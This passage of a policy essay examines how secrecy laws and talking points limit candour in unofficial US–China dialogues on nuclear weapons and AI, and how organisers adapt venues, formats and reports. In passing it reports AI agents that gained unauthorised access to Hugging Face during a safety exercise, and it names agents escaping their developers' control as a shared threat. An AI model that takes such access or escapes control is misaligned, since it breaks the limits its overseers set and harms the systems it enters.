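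Commercial secrecy is the one respect in which AI is clearly worse for candor than nuclear weapons. Like nuclear scientists, Chinese AI engineers protect state secrets, but they also protect their employers' secrets from both Chinese and American competitors. Global Times reports that DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (roughly, fragments of words) for its V4 Pro model around September 2026, while the American company Anthropic charged $20 for its flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. American engineers would like to know how much of that gap comes from better methods, and DeepSeek has good reason not to tell them. Article 4 of the exit rules can also turn a company secret into a matter for the state, if officials regard an explanation given abroad as an illegal export of technology. American engineers have similar secrets to protect, so both sides will often withhold information.

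Chinese professors can probably speak more freely about civilian AI than officers could about missiles, but company engineers are increasingly restricted in the way officers were. Since the engineers know the most about the systems that worry both governments, even a frank dialogue may miss the most important information.

### Which topics survive scripted speakers

Talking points do the least damage when the Americans want China's official position or can check what they hear, and the most when only the Chinese delegates know the answer.

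| Topic | What a scripted delegate can still provide | What the Americans would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The official Chinese meaning of a term | Very little |
| Published safety methods | Papers and tests that Americans can repeat | Why a laboratory rejected other methods |
| Incident notification | The threshold at which Beijing would raise the alarm | Incidents that China has kept quiet |
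| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | General safeguards and a shared sense of danger | How much help current models would give an attacker |
| Military use | The pledge of human control | How the PLA applies it |
| Unreleased capabilities | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Internal policy disputes | The position that won | Who disagreed, and why |

Definitions are a good place to start because the two governments disagree about what to call the subject. The White House says that Xi and Trump agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technologies in their new dialogue. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If Americans mean only the most powerful systems and Chinese officials mean all AI,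 one side might report an incident that the other thinks is outside the agreement. A Chinese scholar can clarify which systems China means without departing from the official line.

Incident notification needs definitions of the same kind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks.

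Experts could draft such thresholds in an unofficial meeting without disclosing any real incident. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Professors can explain how a Chinese reporting law works, but they would probably not know about an accident that a company had reported secretly, and could not safely mention it if they did.

Terrorist misuse of AI falls in the middle. Edelman says Chinese participants have raised the combination of AI and biology as a real concern, and the London declaration covers it. Both sides can agree on the danger in general terms, but discussing whether a particular model would help someone make a pathogen is harder, because the answer may be a company secret, a state secret or information that neither side wants to spread.

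Talking points limit discussion of military AI the most because the official formula is so broad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. Xinhua reported that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Bessent's two statements could conflict over a drone that shoots down another drone, since that is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. A Chinese delegate who repeats Xinhua's words does not tell American participants which reading the PLA follows.

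Thornton considers this question urgent. She writes that incidents involving unmanned vehicles have become more frequent in the western Pacific and that each country needs to know how the other's armed forces are building AI into their nuclear systems. The people who could answer are serving officers, who would need their superiors' permission to go beyond the pledge.

### The official channel in 2026

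Hass says the first official AI dialogue, the only one under the Biden administration, was "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, and Xinhua reported that the exchanges were candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

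The September summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel through which each government can alert the other to incidents. InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the governments would share.

Bessent described the dialogue's aims more fully on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump told reporters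 that they would agree on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or when negotiations would take place (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Washington tightened chip export controls days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump's "guardrails" were a change from his earlier position that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

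Official talks could give unofficial ones more room. A Chinese manager who fears blame for approving a meeting with Americans can now point out that Xi has endorsed the subject. The governments also need help with details. Triolo's thresholds and reporting rules require technical work, and Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. If unofficial experts had compared the two sides' expectations beforehand, the Biden administration's meeting might not have failed.

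But official talks could also replace unofficial ones or leave their participants with less to discuss. Washington ended the nuclear Track 1.5 series partly because it wanted official talks instead. If the new dialogue succeeds, American funders may decide that scholars have done their job, and Chinese officials may prefer to reserve the subject for official talks. Even if the unofficial meetings continue, Chinese scholars will have to respect an official position on questions that used to be open.

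Unofficial talks on testing methods and incident reporting will probably become easier to arrange, because both governments have put these subjects on their agenda. Talks on military AI or on disputes within either government will probably not become easier, because neither leader has invited discussion of them beyond the pledge of human control. It is too early to test these predictions, since the summit took place only in September and a Chinese university can need months to approve a conference.

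### The case against the nuclear comparison

The nuclear series is arguably a poor guide to AI dialogues. In nuclear talks, each country was the main threat to the other, and a frank answer could help an enemy plan a strike. Much of the AI agenda concerns threats to both countries, such as a criminal with a powerful model or an agent that escapes its developer's control. Telling a rival about such a threat is less risky and may prevent a disaster at home. This would explain why the Brookings dialogue survived years in which the nuclear Track 1.5 series collapsed.

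The balance between the two countries is also different in AI than in nuclear weapons. China kept its small nuclear arsenal hidden partly because openness could have made it vulnerable. In AI, the leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its best Chinese rival on one popular ranking in March 2026, according to Stanford University figures cited by Global Times, so China has less weakness to hide. McGuire draws a gloomier conclusion from the narrow gap, since a China that believes it can catch up will compete harder and therefore keep more secrets.

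The scientists' meetings may also have a better precedent than the Beijing and Hawaii series. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet scientists also needed their government's permission to attend. If Pugwash had this influence, experts who are not free to criticise policy can still affect it, provided their government listens to them when they return. The party overruled China's nuclear experts on official talks in the 2010s, but on AI the state has built an institution around some of the scientists' concerns.

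These are good reasons to expect more from AI dialogues than from another nuclear series, but weaker reasons to expect candor. The Brookings dialogue's survival shows that both sides find it worth attending, though the nuclear series also continued for several years after Roberts thought it had reached its limits. The Chinese participants in AI talks work at the same kinds of institutions as those in the nuclear talks, fill in the same forms and report afterwards under the same rules.

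The common-threat argument is also weakest for the most important information. A Chinese engineer who told Americans that his company's model could help someone make a biological weapon would be describing a danger to both countries, but he would also be revealing a flaw in a valuable product and perhaps a state secret. In the nuclear series, Rocket Force officers stopped coming while professors kept meeting Americans in Beijing. The same could happen in AI dialogues, with engineers staying away while professors continue to sign declarations.

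## How organisers adapt their meetings

Organisers of unofficial dialogues can choose where people meet, for how long, whom they invite back and what they write down afterwards, but they cannot change Chinese law or overrule a Chinese employer. Most of the evidence on whether these choices help comes from the organisers themselves. CSIS and Brookings held one meeting partly as a test.

### The Bellagio test

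The two institutions began a project in November 2022 on how people outside government in rival countries can work together. They commissioned four historical studies, on Cold War smallpox eradication and arms control and on US–Chinese cooperation against HIV/AIDS and Ebola. They then tested the lessons in their own Track 2 dialogue, which met for four days in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024.

The organisers chose climate-smart agriculture, meaning farming that emits less, copes with a changing climate and produces more food. American and Chinese leaders had publicly said they wanted to cooperate on it. The subject also caused some friction, because Congress was scrutinising Chinese purchases of American farmland and Beijing wanted to import less American food. CSIS therefore considered it hard enough for a test, though it is much less sensitive than nuclear weapons or AI. The state-run China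 Daily publicised the results in *Case made for bilateral 'climate-smart' agriculture*.

The participants in the discussions described in CSIS's *The Case for U.S.-China Cooperation on Climate-Smart Agriculture* included former officials of the US National Security Council, the trade representative's office and the State and Agriculture departments. There were also former leaders of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and researchers from think tanks, universities and companies in both countries. Many already knew one another. Several Americans had studied or worked in China, and several Chinese had worked and taken advanced degrees in the United States. According to the paper, the organisers thought this improved the discussions.

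The organisers planned three topics: food security in other countries, the limits of sharing farm technology, and international food standards. They dropped the agenda several times, mostly on the third and fourth days, when participants wanted to follow up other ideas. The experts agreed on farming in dry regions, food waste and common ways to measure agriculture's effect on the climate. They also thought alternative proteins deserved more study, although they doubted how well China would protect American companies' intellectual property.

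CSIS concluded that the length, small groups, walks and flexible agenda all helped, as did the fact that participants already knew each other. It called its findings on the neutral venue "somewhat inconclusive". It also found that such efforts are safest where each government can see a national interest in them.

These conclusions are plausible, but the test cannot show what caused the results. The organisers changed the length, venue and format all at once and had no ordinary meeting for comparison. The participants also knew each other well, and the subject was fairly safe. The organisers judged success largely by the ideas both sides supported, which measures cooperation rather than candour. A delegation keeping to its talking points could have agreed on water and food waste, since Beijing was already investing in water-saving technology and had announced goals on waste.

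Some of the methods could also cause trouble for Chinese delegates in a more sensitive field. Employers approve trips for a stated purpose, so a delegate may have to explain spending two days on something else. A broad agenda that lists possible side topics would probably protect delegates better than improvisation. CSIS also recommends paired walks, but some Chinese institutes reportedly forbid scholars to meet foreigners alone. Walks in groups of four would be safer, though people might say less.

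CSIS advises organisers to use simultaneous or whispered interpretation, because pausing every few sentences for an interpreter turns a discussion into a series of speeches. Holding a meeting in only one language can favour the concerns of the side that speaks it. But bringing an interpreter on a walk means that another person hears the conversation.

### Neutral venues and video calls

Organisers hold meetings in third countries to bring back people who fear the other country's border officers. The Brookings–Tsinghua AI dialogue is the best evidence for this approach. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) describes regular meetings in neutral countries, funded by two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The dialogue had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year since October 2019, according to *Development, Application,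 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The venues may have helped it survive, but so did its subject, which worried both governments.

No country is equally convenient for both sides. Italy requires visas of Chinese visitors but not of Americans, and Singapore is much closer to China. A neutral city also makes it harder to meet officials. Roberts notes that Beijing gave the nuclear delegates direct access to people with a stake in the subject, while Hawaii offered an informal setting and both sides had to cope with jet lag. A city with many diplomatic missions can make up for some of the lost access. In June 2026, for example, the Tsinghua delegation to Geneva met China's disarmament ambassador there, according to the university's security centre (CISS 2026).

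Meetings in China can still be productive for Americans willing to travel there. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several Track 2 discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She called them "very substantive", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

Video calls can keep a dialogue going when nobody can travel. CSIS started two Track 2 dialogues with Chinese counterparts early in the pandemic, one on foreign policy and one on science and technology. Both still meet throughout the year, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*.

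People sometimes speak candidly on video. At the nuclear workshop of September 2020, senior Chinese experts described a new willingness in Beijing to talk to Washington "on any topic", as well as continued opposition. One said Beijing's think tanks had the task of recommending subjects. But the participants were the core members of a 15-year series and had read four papers in advance. Strangers would probably have said less. Delegates on a call also cannot tell who else is in the room at the other end or whether anyone is recording.

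### Familiar faces and written papers

Organisers invite the same people back because trust takes years to build. Yao Yunzhu notes in Roberts's volume that an arms control dialogue between committees of Chinese and American scientists began in 1988 and was still going in 2020, after the larger nuclear series had ended. This fits the idea that groups with stable membership last, though a favourable political position also makes it easier to keep the same members.

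A fixed group is fragile if it depends on a few senior people who may retire or lose their employers' permission to attend. Bringing in younger experts, as the nuclear organisers tried to do, reduces that risk, but the group then spends time repeating earlier discussions. The reported limit of two meetings a year with the same foreigner also makes fixed groups harder to maintain.

Organisers use written papers to replace speeches with arguments that the other side can check, but this does not always work. The first nuclear rounds had formal papers, yet Santoro recalls mostly "pre-cooked" talking points from the Chinese side. The discussions improved considerably once the two sides stopped debating policy and worked on shared definitions. American and Chinese scientists published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have released three reports on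 AI terms.

Santoro wants Americans and Chinese to write studies together for use in the meetings, with chairs who keep the discussion on solving problems. At the 2020 workshop, Chinese experts also asked for joint analysis that would lead to joint publications. Co-authors have to agree on evidence, and readers can see where their agreement ends. However, joint writing takes time, and the Chinese author's employer reviews the text and may remove the most interesting part.

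A cleared paper can also protect its author, who knows he can safely repeat its contents. In the 2026 Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both countries should consider the possible benefits of using it there. This is more specific than the leaders' pledge that humans will control nuclear weapons. An American who has read it can ask him about particular command systems without asking him to depart from what he has published.

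### The scholars' visits of 2023

CSIS and Peking University directly used government help. In 2022, during the pandemic, Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Wang Jisi of Peking University each spent several weeks meeting scholars and policy experts in the other's country. Their institutions then arranged two conferences on how to restart academic exchange (Kennedy 2024, *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*).

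In early July 2023, just after the revised counter-espionage law took effect, 12 scholars from American institutions met 17 Chinese scholars at Peking University. Most had not met scholars from the other country in person for more than three and a half years. In October, 12 of the 17 Chinese scholars met 18 scholars from American institutions at CSIS in Washington. Zhu Feng, presumably the Nanjing University specialist whose visa FBI agents had cancelled, is on the participant list for Beijing but not for Washington.

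China's foreign ministry, the US State Department and both countries' embassies processed the visas quickly and answered the organisers' questions. In Washington, the Chinese visitors met the senior State Department official for East Asia and Sarah Beran, who handled China at the National Security Council. In the group's announcement of the trip, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, praised exchanges between scholars. After the visitors returned, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America met an American delegation in Beijing, according to Zhuang in *China-US relations*. The Henry Luce Foundation, an American charity, supported the project, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation paid for the Chinese scholars' participation.

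Kennedy and his Chinese co-author, Yu Tiejun, write that participants made few politically correct remarks and disagreed with their own side as much as with the other. These would be signs of candor, but the organisers were describing their own event, and its main subject was scholarly exchange, which everyone there wanted more of. Chinese scholars had already complained publicly about restrictions on such exchange.

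The essays that came out of the conferences give outsiders evidence they can check. The organisers let the authors choose their subjects and did not seek a common position. Dai Xin of Peking University wrote about the chilling effects of data regulations on research, and Wang Jisi wrote about the reshaping of China's ideology. Some prominent scholars could evidently still publish on awkward subjects under their own names in March 2024, though they could leave out whatever seemed too risky.

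### Official backing

Government support makes it easier for Chinese scholars to attend because it protects the managers who approve their trips. It also gives scholars a reason to speak. CSIS argues that a Track 2 dialogue works only if each side believes the other will pass on what it hears.

According to Beran, after Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the White House floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level and subjects of future talks, then took them into official negotiations. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track 2 discussions, told KPBS that years of quiet discussion of this kind made possible the leaders' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither example proves that the leaders would not have agreed without Track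 2 discussions.

Official support may also keep delegates closer to the government's position. A ministry that helps a delegation travel can also brief it, and delegates who expect officials to read their reports have a reason to please them. Official backing also reduces deniability, which David Edelman of the Brookings dialogue considers one of the main advantages of Track 2. If a ministry has visibly sponsored a meeting, the other government will find it harder to believe that a proposal made there was only a scholar's idea.

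There is little direct evidence that backing has this effect, and the nuclear series is a counterexample, because Chinese delegates were most open in the years when serving officers and diplomats attended in large numbers. Officials' aims for a meeting probably matter more than whether they approve of it. In Beran's example, officials wanted reactions to several options, so participants had something to explore. Officials who want someone to defend a position will send people who can recite it. Organisers could ask both governments for questions they want answered instead of positions, although either could refuse.

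American support has also weakened. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than earlier administrations did. Beran, who will soon lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several dialogues, plans to start its next meeting from whatever Trump and Xi say together. Chinese delegates can safely discuss Xi's own words, but they may find it hard to go beyond them.

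### Reports without names

Organisers want to tell sponsors and the public what they learned without exposing anyone. At a workshop in Shanghai in December 2019, Pugwash let participants report what was discussed but not attribute anything to an individual (Pugwash 2019). The organisers did not seek consensus and encouraged participants to express different views. Sacks thinks people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus.

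Other formats are less open. The old nuclear series produced a short news release agreed by both sides, and the American organisers published brief summaries. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance and Trade* (2025), which reports on a 2024 climate finance dialogue in New York, was issued in the names of the four chairs, two of them Chinese, which makes them responsible for it.

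A joint text is the most cautious format. The consensus document from an October 2025 dialogue, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), recommends continued discussion of AI safety and data governance but steers cooperation towards areas where national security concerns are "less sensitive".

Leaving out speakers' names protects them less than it seems to. If 12 Chinese experts attend a meeting and the organisers publish the list, a reader who sees a remark by "a Chinese expert" has a one-in-twelve chance of guessing the speaker. If the organisers describe the speaker as "a senior Chinese expert" and only four are senior, the chance is one in four. If they describe him as "a retired missile officer" and only one attended, the reader can identify him. Chinese officials may also have reports from his colleagues, so leaving out his name mainly hides him from the public.

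### What organisers owe Chinese participants

A Chinese participant who answers an indiscreet question at a dialogue may risk his job or, under the secrecy and counter-espionage laws, his freedom, while the American who asked it usually risks only an awkward silence. The CSIS advice on discretion is mainly about making conversations productive. The suggestions in the table go further, but they are inferences from Chinese law and from how delegations report, not an established code.

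| | Safer | Better avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How a published policy would apply to an invented crisis; what evidence would change someone's mind | Unpublished numbers; who took which side in an internal dispute; how the speaker knows |
| Notes | Arguments, without the speakers | Recordings, exact quotations, who talked privately with whom |
| Reports | A summary that participants have checked | A speaker's rank, former post or employer; praise for unusual frankness |

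The right-hand column includes much of what American sponsors most want to know. If a participant volunteers an account of an internal debate, as Chinese delegates did in 2008, organisers need not stop him. But pressing him for the names of those who disagreed adds to his legal risk and does little to help the Americans understand the policy.

Participants should also know beforehand who is paying and who will receive the notes. According to The Wire China, the Pentagon and White House asked retired American officers to sound out Chinese counterparts in November 2023. The Americans included Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Chinese officers probably assumed that the Americans had been asked to do this. A younger scholar might not, and could not judge the risk of taking part without knowing.

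Organisers can have each side pay for its own delegates, or take money from private foundations instead of the Pentagon, to reduce the risk that investigators treat foreign funding as collusion. Neither arrangement would protect someone who disclosed a secret.

Careful organisers will publish the least about meetings where Chinese participants spoke most openly. Their public summaries therefore probably understate how candid the discussions still are, and a sponsor who judges a dialogue only by its published report may stop funding a good one. Private briefings can correct this, but each one increases the number of people who know what a Chinese participant said.
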